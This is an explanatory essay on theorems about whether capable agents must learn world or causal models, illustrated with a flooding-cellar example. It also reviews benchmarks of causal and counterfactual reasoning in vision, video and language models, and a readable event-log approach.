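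Three bits is very little, because describing how this cellar changes takes 12 independent probabilities. With 20 states and five actions, an optimal policy provides 46 bits about an environment that takes 1,900 such probabilities to describe.

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. But the pump that never stops provides the same three bits as any other policy. Those bits come from the observer's knowledge that the policy is optimal, which implies that "on" is the better choice at each level, although nothing in the pump represents this. The figure also depends on how little the observer already knows, so a householder who expects pumps to remove water would learn less.

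So an agent needs hardly any knowledge to be good at one task in one environment. The stronger theorems are about agents that do well under many conditions or can achieve many goals.

### How a robot's decisions reveal a causal graph

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, whose result also depends on the state of the environment. Someone intervenes in the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value, or by shifting or flipping it without regard to the other variables. They may also mix interventions, carrying out one with some probability and another otherwise. The agent is told the mixture but must decide without further training. If it makes the best decision for every mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the result.

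The proof depends on finding the point where the best decision switches. Suppose a robot that can't see the sky, the pump or the water decides each evening whether to carry the householder's papers up from the cellar. Carrying them costs £20 of effort, and a flood would ruin papers worth £100, so the robot should carry them whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.2.

We tell the robot that someone will run the pump all night with probability q, and will otherwise flood the cellar with a hose. If p is the probability of a flood with the pump running, the overall probability is qp + (1 − q). The robot carries the papers when q is low and leaves them when q is high. It switches where the overall probability is exactly 0.2, so we can solve for p:

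p = 1 − 0.8/q

If the robot already carries the papers at q = 1, we replace the hose with someone who keeps the cellar dry. The overall probability is then qp, and p = 0.2/q. With the flood rates used earlier for this cellar, a perfect robot would behave as follows:

| Intervention | Alternative in the mixture | The robot switches at q = | Implied probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | Flood the cellar | 0.94 | 0.15 |
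| Keep the pump off | Keep the cellar dry | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Make it rain | Keep the cellar dry | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Make it rain and run the pump | Keep the cellar dry | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Make it rain and keep the pump off | Keep the cellar dry | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first two rows show that the pump affects flooding, although we have looked at neither. The last three reveal how the rain sensor works. When it rains and nobody touches the pump, the probability of a flood is 0.40. If the sensor runs the pump on a fraction s of rainy nights, then

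0.30s + 0.80(1 − s) = 0.40

so s = 0.8, which is the sensor's actual rate. Nobody asked the robot about the sensor, and its only decision was about papers. Richens and Everitt repeat this step to work backwards from the result, using the probabilities they have already found to calculate the next ones upstream.

The theorem has some exceptions, so it covers only "almost all" environments. For instance, a variable that changes how much the results vary but not their average never affects the best decision, so no switch in the agent's decision could reveal it.

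The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its decisions are, on average, up to £2 worse than the best ones. It may then switch a little too early or too late, and our estimates could range from 0.13 to 0.17 with the pump on and from 0.41 to 0.50 with it off. These ranges are far enough apart to show that the pump matters, but we might miss a weaker influence. In general, when the regret is small, the errors in our estimates grow in proportion to it.

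Richens and Everitt used this procedure to find out which of two hidden yes-or-no variables affected the other in each of 1,000 randomly generated environments. In place of a trained agent, they used a program that calculated the best decision but chose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected result between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The procedure can therefore tolerate mistakes of this kind, but the simulation did not test whether any trained system meets the theorem's conditions.

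### Competence under every intervention

Those conditions are extremely demanding. The robot must respond correctly to every mixture of interventions on every variable, such as one that makes it rain with probability 0.49 and keeps the cellar dry otherwise. People often misjudge unfamiliar conditions, so a system could match them without being this robust. That is a reason to doubt Richens and Everitt's claim to have resolved the conjecture, which they trace to Pearl, that human-level AI needs causal reasoning. They expect agents robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish which parts.

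Another possible objection is that the argument is circular, since an agent that acts well under every intervention has to know a lot about interventions. The sensor example is a good answer, because the robot needs to respond only to the risk to its papers, and it is not obvious that this should reveal how rain affects a pump. Still, much of the causal knowledge in the conclusion comes from requiring good decisions under every intervention. If we had required them only on ordinary nights, knowing the overall flood rate would have been enough.

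The theorem assumes that the agent is told exactly which intervention has occurred, which may seem unrealistic. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs to know at least as much. That is right for an agent that must rely on what it already knows, but not for one that can learn afresh after each change. In one of their examples, a doctor learns by trial and error whether to prescribe a painkiller in a population where one of two hidden diseases has been cured. An observer who compared the doctor's decisions across many such populations could work out how the diseases are related. The doctor would not need to know this, only whether the painkiller was worth giving in each population. The theorem therefore implies causal knowledge only for agents that have to get things right without practice.

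The theorem also leaves out agents whose decisions change the environment in ways that affect the outcome. Running the pump affects the water, unlike carrying papers upstairs, so a pump controller isn't covered. Most robots and game-playing agents aren't covered either. Richens and Everitt call the covered cases unmediated tasks. They expect the result to extend beyond these tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, but they haven't proved that it does.

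I think the theorem is most useful in reverse. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under every intervention, because the agent's decisions would then reveal a causal model that the data can't determine. For example, no method could guarantee good decisions about the pump from the log that omits the weather.

### Agents that can reach many goals

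Richens and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that do change their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent can see the complete state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "get the water below the mark, then switch off the pump", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

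√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that an hour of pumping brings the water down from the mark. We give a pump controller a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then bring the water down in at most k of the next 25 attempts, or press a red button and then bring it down in more than k. It has to press a button before the first attempt, so it should press red if k is small and green if k is large. When the true probability is 0.7, a perfect controller first presses green at k = 18, and the estimate is (18 − ½)/25 = 0.70. A controller with δ = 0.1 might switch at 17 instead, which would give an estimate of 0.66.

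Brooks's advice doesn't help with a goal like this, because the controller can watch the water during the 25 attempts but must choose a button before there is anything to watch. A machine that only senses and reacts can do well when it can observe before acting, as the rain sensor does, but not when it must choose in advance.

The 25 attempts make a goal of 51 steps, because each involves getting into position and then getting the right outcome, and the button adds one more. For a transition with probability 0.5, the guarantee improves as follows:

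| Sub-goals (n) | Shortfall (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

The last row is surprising because its agent reveals slightly more than one that nearly always does its best at 51-step goals, even though it achieves its very long goals only a tenth as often as it could.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the pump's motor burns out once in 100 runs, the possible error at 51 sub-goals is 0.021, about twice the probability of a burnout. An agent could therefore treat a burnout as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

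Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model. Richens and colleagues show that if every goal must come true at the very next step, you can't infer any limit on any transition probability from even a perfect agent's choices. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would pump if pumping worked 90 per cent of the time and waiting 80 per cent, and it would also pump if those figures were 2 per cent and 1 per cent. This is compatible with the three bits that an optimal policy provides in the cellar. Learning that one action beats another rules out half of the possible environments, but either action could still have almost any probability of success.

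Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. This was the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Test goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
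| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, the experiment tested only agents designed to learn an explicit transition function and plan with it, though the procedure had no access to that function. The remaining errors probably come from the agents' own estimates of the transition probabilities. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average. To challenge Brooks, researchers would need to run the same test on agents trained without a model.

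A transition function also contains less information than a full causal model. Suppose the state records both a water level and an alarm, and one affects the other within a single time step. The same transition function can fit a world in which the water affects the alarm and one in which the alarm affects the water. An agent that can't touch the alarm could reach every goal without knowing which world it is in. If somebody disconnected the alarm, however, the agent would need to know whether the water level depends on it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

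### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems assume a limit on the agent's regret in every case, and the second also assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe its whole environment. Real agents break all of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops these conditions by treating each either-or goal as a bet.

If an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, then

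regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the regret is 0.03. If the better bet wins 80 per cent of the time, the agent can choose wrongly in at most 4 per cent of cases. If it wins 51 per cent of the time, the agent could choose wrongly in 76 per cent of cases, because the two bets are almost equally good. An agent with low regret must therefore be right about clear-cut questions but can be wrong about close ones. The reasoning also covers agents that act at random, because w is a probability.

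When the agent can see the full state, Nayebi uses these bets to estimate every transition probability. For k attempts and average regret δ̄, the average error is at most

t/√k + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks like 1/k

where t and c are constants that depend on which bets count as clear-cut, and c is below 1. The first part shrinks as the goals get longer, but the second never falls below the average regret.

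This makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20. Suppose an agent always bets that an outcome will be rare, then moves at random until it has made enough attempts. It knows nothing about its environment, but when the number of attempts is large, it loses only about 5 per cent of what a perfect agent would achieve, averaged over all the bets. So an average regret of 5 per cent is no evidence of a model in this environment, and in one with 1,000 states, even 0.1 per cent would not be. Like the pump that never stops, this agent always makes the same choice. Nayebi excludes constant answers from the results on hidden states by requiring a good number of clear-cut tests on each side.

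Nayebi shows that the estimated probabilities can be used to answer questions at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy if choosing an action counts as an intervention. They can't in general be used to answer counterfactual questions, because the same probabilities fit worlds that differ in what would have happened otherwise. Nayebi describes this as the same level that Richens and Everitt reach, but Nayebi's result covers fewer interventions. The bets reveal only the effects of the agent's own actions, whereas the robot's decisions revealed the effect of rain on the pump.

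The problem is harder when part of the state is hidden, because the agent can't tell exactly what situation it is in. Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must remember. Suppose the water is at 15 centimetres on two evenings, but it has been rising for an hour on the first and falling for an hour on the second. With the pump on, the water will be higher in an hour with probability 0.8 on the first evening and 0.2 on the second. An agent that remembers only the current level has to bet the same way on both evenings, so its average regret is at least 0.375. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes the two evenings.

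This is a good argument that agents need information about the past when they can't see everything. It doesn't show that they need a timeline, because one variable for "rising" or "falling" would be enough here. The agent also need not remember differences that its tasks never test.

Bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that they can't reveal the probability itself, even if the agent is perfect. To find it, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances of winning range from 5 to 95 per cent, a perfect agent's choices give the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the agent's average regret is 1 per cent, the limit on the typical error rises to 0.15.

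### Does the agent have the model?

These theorems show that an outsider could calculate a model from a capable agent's choices. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. The theorems don't show that the agent has such a model and uses it to decide what to do.

A table of correct answers would pass the same tests. Recovering a transition function for 20 states and five actions, with 25 attempts per goal, takes about 52,000 either-or goals. A programmer who knew the environment could store the right first action for each in a small file. The outsider's procedure would recover the transition function from that file, even though an agent using it would do no planning and have no separate record of any probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with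 it.

The table becomes less plausible as the goals become more varied. The same environment allows astronomically many sequences of 51 sub-goals, too many for any file to store the best action for each. An agent that did well at goals it had not been prepared for would probably be calculating its answers from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable argument that general agents have world models, but it relies on limited storage, which the theorems do not assume.

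It also leaves Brooks a partial defence. An agent can have a great deal of knowledge spread through its habits of response without any component that an engineer would recognise as a model. The theorems rule out an agent that can reach many distant goals but whose behaviour doesn't depend on how its environment works. Richens and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is "no model-free path to general agents". That is fair as a claim about what an agent must have learned, at least in the simple environments they consider. But designers can still leave out an explicit model and let training find another way to encode the same information.

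The recovered model may also differ from the agent's own beliefs. Richens and colleagues recover the true transition function by assuming that the agent performs well. Suppose the pump's motor has burnt out but the controller still expects it to work. The controller will then make bad decisions, and the guarantee no longer applies. Someone looking for the cause of those decisions would need the controller's beliefs, including the false one about the motor. To recover beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The proof still works, but it now assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

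### Can a person read it?

Richens and Everitt hope their result will close the gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to research they cite, has not improved our understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that if a controller is capable and robust enough, we can always extract an interpretable causal model of the system it controls. AlphaFold may not meet that condition. It is very accurate at the task it was trained for, but nobody has shown that it adapts to every intervention on the folding process.

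Even with a suitable agent, the person extracting the model supplies much of what makes it readable. In the example with the papers, we already had a list of variables with names like "rain" and "pump", and we knew how bad a flood would be. We inferred from the robot's decisions how those variables were connected, but we could not have inferred which variables to use.

Extracting a transition function has a similar problem, and the number of questions grows quickly with the number of states. Suppose we describe the cellar by the water level in whole centimetres from 0 to 60, ten intensities of rain, whether the pump is on and whether the sensor works. This gives 2,440 states and, with two actions, about 12 million transition probabilities. With 25 attempts per goal, an efficient search takes about five questions for each probability, or 60 million in total. A simulated agent could perhaps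 answer them all, but the householder would still have to work out from the probabilities whether to buy a bigger pump.

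## How well do current systems answer causal and counterfactual questions?

A few thousand well-chosen questions can show a good deal about what a system knows, although asking it sixty million to recover its world model would be impractical. Researchers have tested text-only language models, video generators, and vision-language models, which take in pictures or video and answer in words.

### Collisions on a tabletop

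Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, built the best-known test with video. They simulated 20,000 five-second clips of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, and a program generated more than 300,000 questions of four types:

- **Descriptive:** How many metal objects are moving when the video ends?
- **Explanatory:** Which objects or events were responsible for this collision?
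- **Predictive:** What will happen next? (The simulation runs for two seconds longer than the clip.)
- **Counterfactual:** What would have happened without the grey object?

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other questions offer up to four options, several of which may be right. A system gets credit for one of these questions only if it judges every option correctly.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
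|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 8% | 26% | 10% |
| MAC (V+), a 2019 network | 86% | 22% | 43% | 25% |
| NS-DR (2019) | 88% | 80% | 69% | 42% |
| ALOE (2021) | 94% | 96% | 88% | 76% |
| Rovai's event log (2026) | 98% | 99.9% | 70% | 60% |

MAC could answer questions about what was in the videos but did badly on the other questions. NS-DR, which has a separate component for predicting motion, did much better, and ALOE outscored it two years later. The last row shows Rovai's event-log system, which reads the simulator's records instead of the video, so its scores don't measure vision.

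Rovai's system answers explanatory questions by searching backwards through the log for earlier events that involved the same objects, and it is almost never wrong. This works because Yi and colleagues count a collision as responsible for whatever next happens to the same object, and for everything that follows from that. If one ball nudges another that would have hit the cube anyway, the nudge still counts as responsible for the hit. People in the billiard experiments judged differently, denying that a ball had made a difference when the result would have been the same without it. A high explanatory score therefore shows that a system can trace a chain of events, which mostly requires knowing their order.

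The same backward search does much worse on counterfactual questions, because removing an object can lead to a new collision that isn't in the log. To predict that collision, a system has to simulate the altered scene. But everything that affects the outcome is visible in the clip, so the questions don't test the hardest part of counterfactual reasoning, which is inferring hidden factors like the cellar's groundwater. Once a system has the positions and speeds, it only has to run the scene again with one object missing.

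General-purpose models are hard to compare with the systems in the table. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) reports that small vision-language models trained on CLEVRER were right on 74 to 91 per cent of individual items, most of which were single options. If errors on different options were independent, a model that was right on 90 per cent of options would get all four right on only 66 per cent of four-option questions. *Video Active Perception* (2026) also counts unanswered questions as errors. In its tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose no option on 25.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, and still chose none on 14.2 per cent after those questions were retried.

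Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, added controls that make such scores easier to interpret. They asked 105 counterfactual questions, each with four options and one right answer. The models received eight frames from the video in order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames. Here are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after reinforcement learning on CLEVRER questions:

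| Frames | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Shuffled | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| None | 17.1% | 27.6% |

The model improved most when tested without the video, and the training data may explain why. When a question had several correct options, Sadhu and Cooper's conversion program kept only the last correct option as the answer. In a test set of 300 questions converted in the same way, the answer was D 52 per cent of the time. A model that always answered D would score 26.7 per cent on the 105 questions, very close to this model's score without any frames.

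Putting the frames in the right order made no clear difference to this model, or in 38 of the 41 comparisons across all models and test sets. This is surprising for questions about moving objects, although a model can sometimes work out the order from the frames themselves. The training also cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about real videos from 70.7 to 44.0 per cent. Most of Gemma-3-12B's improvement, however, probably did depend on the video, since it gained 22.9 points with the video and only 5.7 without it.

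### Choosing the picture that comes next

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) splits world modelling into 23 abilities and reports 517 experiments on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its benchmark, WM-ABench, has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. Some questions test perception, such as which object is moving faster. Others test prediction, often by showing a scene and an action and asking which of four pictures shows the result.

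The wrong pictures show what would have followed a different action or starting point. Gao and colleagues call these counterfactual states, but the model only has to predict the effect of one action, which is a question about intervention. The wrong pictures are still useful because they look so much like the right one that a model can't rule them out just for looking implausible.

| Task | Best model | People | Guessing |
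|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object's path (first simulator) | 31.3% | 76% | 25% |
| Recognise an object's path (second simulator) | 41.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Predict the result of a drop | 95.3% | 100% | 25% |
| Predict the result of a push | 33.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Predict the result of a collision | 47.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Predict where several moves take a robot | 43.8% | 90% | 25% |

Gao and colleagues describe all 11 models as near-random at recognising paths. That is fair for the first simulator, where they scored between 24 and 31 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did noticeably better than guessing in the second. Qwen2-VL's results on drops and pushes are more informative, because a model with a general grasp of how objects move should not vary so much between tasks and simulators. It correctly predicted the outcome of 95.3 per cent of drops but only 20 per cent of pushes in the same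 simulator, and it scored 59.2 per cent on drops from another simulator.

Perception errors could explain bad predictions, so Gao and colleagues looked separately at scenes in which the models had answered every relevant perception question correctly. Scores for collisions, slides and drops changed by between −1.1 and 3.6 points. The models apparently perceived these scenes well enough but still couldn't predict what would happen. They had also learned some false associations, such as a tendency to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones.

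These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Video generators as simulators

A video generator can show its prediction instead of choosing an answer from a list. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested nine systems that produce or predict video. In one part, eight of them had to follow instructions about either an agent or its surroundings. For example, a system might have to show a car driving on while light rain begins and then gets heavier.

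Six of the eight systems did worse when the instruction was about the surroundings than when it was about agents. Average scores out of 100 were 57 for agents and 43 for surroundings, and no system scored above 52 for surroundings. This is roughly the gap one would expect from systems that have learned a transition function but not a full causal model. But a vision-language model scored the clips on how well they followed the instructions, so some generators may have scored low because they are bad at drawing things like rain.

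Another part tested whether simulations help a robot plan. A vision-language model proposed several actions, a world model simulated each, and the planner picked the action whose simulated result was closest to the goal. One world model, PAN, raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points on household tasks and 23.4 on arranging blocks. The other three gave small or inconsistent benefits.

These percentages come from only 15 household tasks and 47 block tasks, so PAN's advantage amounts to four extra successes in the first set and 11 in the second. The result is an encouraging sign that a good simulation can improve decisions, but it needs an independent test because the same team built PAN and the benchmark.

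All the systems lost consistency as they simulated more actions. WAN 2.1 fell from about 90 to 30 per cent over nine rounds. PAN declined most slowly, but its overall consistency score was only 64.

### Recall or reasoning?

Researchers disagree less about language models' scores than about what the scores mean. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were hopeful in a 2023 paper subtitled *Opening a New Frontier for Causality*. In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), they argue that training text contains many statements of causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, and that a model can learn which words go together in these statements and repeat them when asked, without inferring anything about causes.

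A parrot of this kind can be useful. If the householder only wants to know whether pumps help to prevent floods, a remembered answer is as good as a reasoned one. The difference matters when her case is not like the ones in the training text. Changing a familiar question shows how researchers can tell the two apart:

| Version | Question | Remembered answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | If she switches the pump on, is a flood less likely? | Yes | Yes |
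| New names | A zorp lowers the chance of a blick. If she switches the zorp on, is a blick less likely? | None | Yes |
| Invented world | In this house, the pump brings water in. If she switches it on, is a flood less likely? | Yes | No |
| Paired, level 2 | It will rain tonight. If she runs the pump, will she probably avoid a flood? | Yes | Yes |
| Paired, level 3 | Last night the water peaked at 50 centimetres with the pump off. The pump lowers the peak by 25, and 20 counts as a flood. Would running it have prevented the flood? | Yes | No |

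Tests can replace familiar words with new names while keeping the causal structure. A stricter test uses an invented world where the remembered answer is wrong, because odd vocabulary can't explain a model's failure there. Paired questions check whether a model distinguishes an action's general effect (level 2) from the effect the action would have had in one particular case (level 3). A model that always says pumps help would get the level 2 question right and the level 3 question wrong.

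### What controlled tests found

*Vernier* (2026) describes a renaming test that researchers have applied to three established sets of causal questions, including CLadder, a 2023 benchmark that covers Pearl's hierarchy. They replace variable names with placeholders and leave the causal graph and the correct answer unchanged. *Vernier* examines the gap between models' scores on the original and renamed questions, and whether renaming destroys information that a model needs or only changes how it represents the problem. It also cites a 2025 finding by Hao and colleagues that renaming variables lowered scores in mathematical reasoning by several points.

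A drop in scores after renaming doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the original, because unfamiliar names are also harder to work with. *ALIAS* (2026) identifies this problem in a study of software specifications. *MemoReason* (2026) suggests a way to separate the two explanations. It replaced real names in documents with fictitious ones, which changed the answers to some questions but not others. All nine models did significantly worse on the questions whose answers changed, but only three did significantly worse on the rest. If unfamiliar names were the main problem, most of the models should have done worse on both. The questions weren't about causes, but the same comparison would work for ones that are.

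Asking about recent events is another way to keep models from answering from memory. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did well on widely discussed topics but much worse on CausalProbe 2024, a new set of questions built from material they had probably not seen. The new questions might also have been harder, which could explain some of the drop. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reduces this problem by using CLadder's own generator to produce new questions, which should be much like the old ones.

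Models have also had trouble with questions about invented worlds. Suppose a model has learned that rain makes plants grow and that alarms wake people up. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) asks questions roughly like "If rain set off alarms instead, would rain wake people up?" To answer, the model has to combine the new link with something it has already learned. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, cite this work among the evidence that models often answer from real-world facts when a premise contradicts them. One explanation, from *Better Think Thrice* (2026), is that training text mostly records what happened under real conditions, so it contains plenty of answers to the original question and hardly any to the altered one.

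Some models also do worse when a sentence names the effect before the cause, according to *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025). This resembles the trouble models had with flashbacks and suggests that they partly rely on the usual word order.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models with questions about what would happen if someone intervened in a small network of cells that switch one another on or off. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of 25 correctly. The test was small, and the model may have seen similar diagrams in training because philosophers have written about them for decades, but knowing facts about pumps or smoking would not have helped.

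A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge either. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter model whose yes-or-no answers failed to express the direction of a causal link. A probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, could still identify that direction. The probe worked even on questions that avoided words like "cause", so it was not just detecting vocabulary. At least for that model, some of the difficulty was in turning what it had represented into an answer.

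Recall therefore probably inflates the scores, as Zečević and colleagues argued, but it does not account for everything models can do. The strongest systems are newer than the 2025 studies, so it is unclear how much recall inflates their scores.

### Questions without an answer key

Wang and colleagues tested more capable models on more open-ended questions. Their WhatIfBench has 220 questions from sources such as web forums, rewritten to make the premise explicit. A question might be what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Nobody knows, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade each answer's explanation, not its conclusion, in two ways. The process score is the share of causal links extracted from the answer that its text clearly supports. The rubric score depends on whether the answer keeps to the premise, includes the important mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty.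 The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

The process score measures whether an answer is coherent. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't assess whether the causal claims are true in the real world, so an answer that clearly claimed that pumps cause rain could get full marks for that link. GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that it got about two thirds of the questions right. The model that graded the answers also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, the top scorer. Human graders broadly agreed with it, with a correlation of 0.83 for final scores, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

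Wang and colleagues labelled the faults in every answer that scored below 60. Among these weak answers, 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's drifted from the premise back to the real world, compared with 30 to 39 per cent for the other five models. This is the error one would expect from a model that only repeats its training text, and GPT-5.5, the best of the six, seems less prone to it. Gaps in the causal chain were more common, appearing in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and at least 60 per cent of those from nearly all the other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures do not show the limit of what current systems can do.

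### Abilities that still lack good tests

There are already tests of event ordering and rule induction that have definite answers and use unfamiliar material, such as new stories with flashbacks or games without instructions. Interventions are also fairly easy to test, because a simulator can carry out any action and record the result. The weak point of intervention tests is coverage, since most WM-ABench questions are about an agent's own actions and models only have to pick an answer from a list.

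Counterfactuals are harder to test because, as *Causal Cartographer* (2025) points out, only the factual world is observable, which pushes researchers towards synthetic data. CLEVRER's questions have definite answers, but its events include no hidden disturbances. WhatIfBench asks realistic questions that have no definite answers. ComPhy, an extension of CLEVRER, partly fills this gap by giving objects hidden masses and charges, which a system must work out from other videos. A fuller test would give a general-purpose model one outcome of a simulated event, ask what would have happened under another action, and then replay the event with that action and the same disturbance to get the answer. The researchers who studied boats in hidden currents already had simulators that could do this, but they used them on specially trained models.

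Such a test should also include questions that the evidence can't settle. For example, a householder who knows only the two flood rates can't tell whether last night's flood would have happened anyway. Benchmarks that accept only a single option or a yes-or-no answer can't give credit for a range.

Abstraction is tested least well. CLEVRER's questions already mention "the grey object", and CLadder's name their variables, so the test's designers have already chosen what the system should consider. To test whether a system can choose for itself, researchers could give it a long record of the water in both rooms of the cellar, let it keep only one number per night, and then ask whether moving water from one room to the other would save the boxes of papers. A system that had kept the total would get this wrong, because moving water between the rooms doesn't change the total.

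## How can a world model be made readable?

A system could answer every question about the cellar correctly and still give nobody a way to check its reasoning. If it predicted that moving water from one room to the other would save the boxes of papers, the householder could follow its advice or ignore it, but she couldn't find out what the prediction rested on. Researchers have tried three ways of giving people something to inspect:

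| Approach | What a person can inspect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model from readable parts | Every event and rule | Somebody has to supply the events and rules |
| Train a network to organise part of its activity | Chosen quantities, such as objects and contacts | Training needs extra labels, and the rest of the network stays opaque |
| Examine a network after training | Whatever variables researchers think to look for | Performance doesn't suffer, but the description may be wrong |

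### Replaying a log of events

Rovai's event-log system answers a counterfactual question by copying the log up to a chosen moment, making one change, then replaying what follows under its fixed rules. For the collisions in CLEVRER, it uses the backward search as a shortcut instead of simulating the altered scene.

Suppose a red ball hits a blue ball after one second, a grey ball hits the red one after two, and the blue ball hits a cube after three. To decide whether the blue ball would have hit the cube without the red ball, the system takes three steps:

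1. It starts from the collision with the cube and looks for earlier events that involved the blue ball or the cube. It finds the red ball's hit at one second.
2. From that hit, it looks for events before one second that involved the red or blue ball. There are none, so it stops.
3. The red ball took part in an event that it found, so it concludes that the blue ball would not have hit the cube.

The time limit in the second step rules out the grey ball, which hit the red one too late to affect the blue one. An earlier version of the system searched back from three seconds at every step, so it would have counted the grey ball as a cause too. Correcting this raised the score on explanatory questions from 92.3 to 99.9 per cent.

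Rovai sketches a proof that the shortcut gives the right answer under three conditions. The log must include every event that depends on the state of the objects, which is the closed-event assumption. Events that don't trace back to the removed object must not depend on it. Finally, removing the object must not lead to any new event.

These conditions don't quite justify the shortcut. As with CLEVRER's explanatory questions, a nudge counts as responsible for a collision that would have happened anyway. The proof would work only if we counted the slightly earlier or later collision as a new event, which breaks the third condition. We can at least find this flaw by reading the method, which would be impossible with a table of network parameters.

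Rovai tested the system on all 75,618 questions in CLEVRER's validation set. The backward search alone answered 48.0 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly. Rovai raised this to 59.9 per cent by adding a rule of thumb for new collisions, which assumes that if the removed object had hit two others, those two would have hit each other. A general-purpose physics simulator answered only 19.6 per cent correctly, probably because its physics didn't match that of the program that made the videos.

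The system still trailed ALOE on counterfactual questions and on questions about what happens next, but being readable did not lower its score on the other two types of question. To predict what happens next, the system assumes that every object keeps moving in a straight line and predicts a collision if two will pass close enough. Changing the distance and time limits for this test raised the score from 54.4 to 69.5 per cent. Rovai reports both figures on the same questions, so some of the improvement may come from tuning the limits to those questions.

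The system did have the advantage of a ready-made log. Rovai also tested it on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. It scored 95.3 per cent when it was given the scene descriptions that come with the dataset, while a small vision-language model that was given the photographs scored 69 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. But when a language model had to write the scene descriptions, the system's accuracy was only 30 per cent, though on just 30 questions. Rovai writes the system's vocabulary by hand for each subject. In the cellar example, someone would have to decide what counts as a flood and when it starts before the log could include one.

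### Objects, motions and contacts

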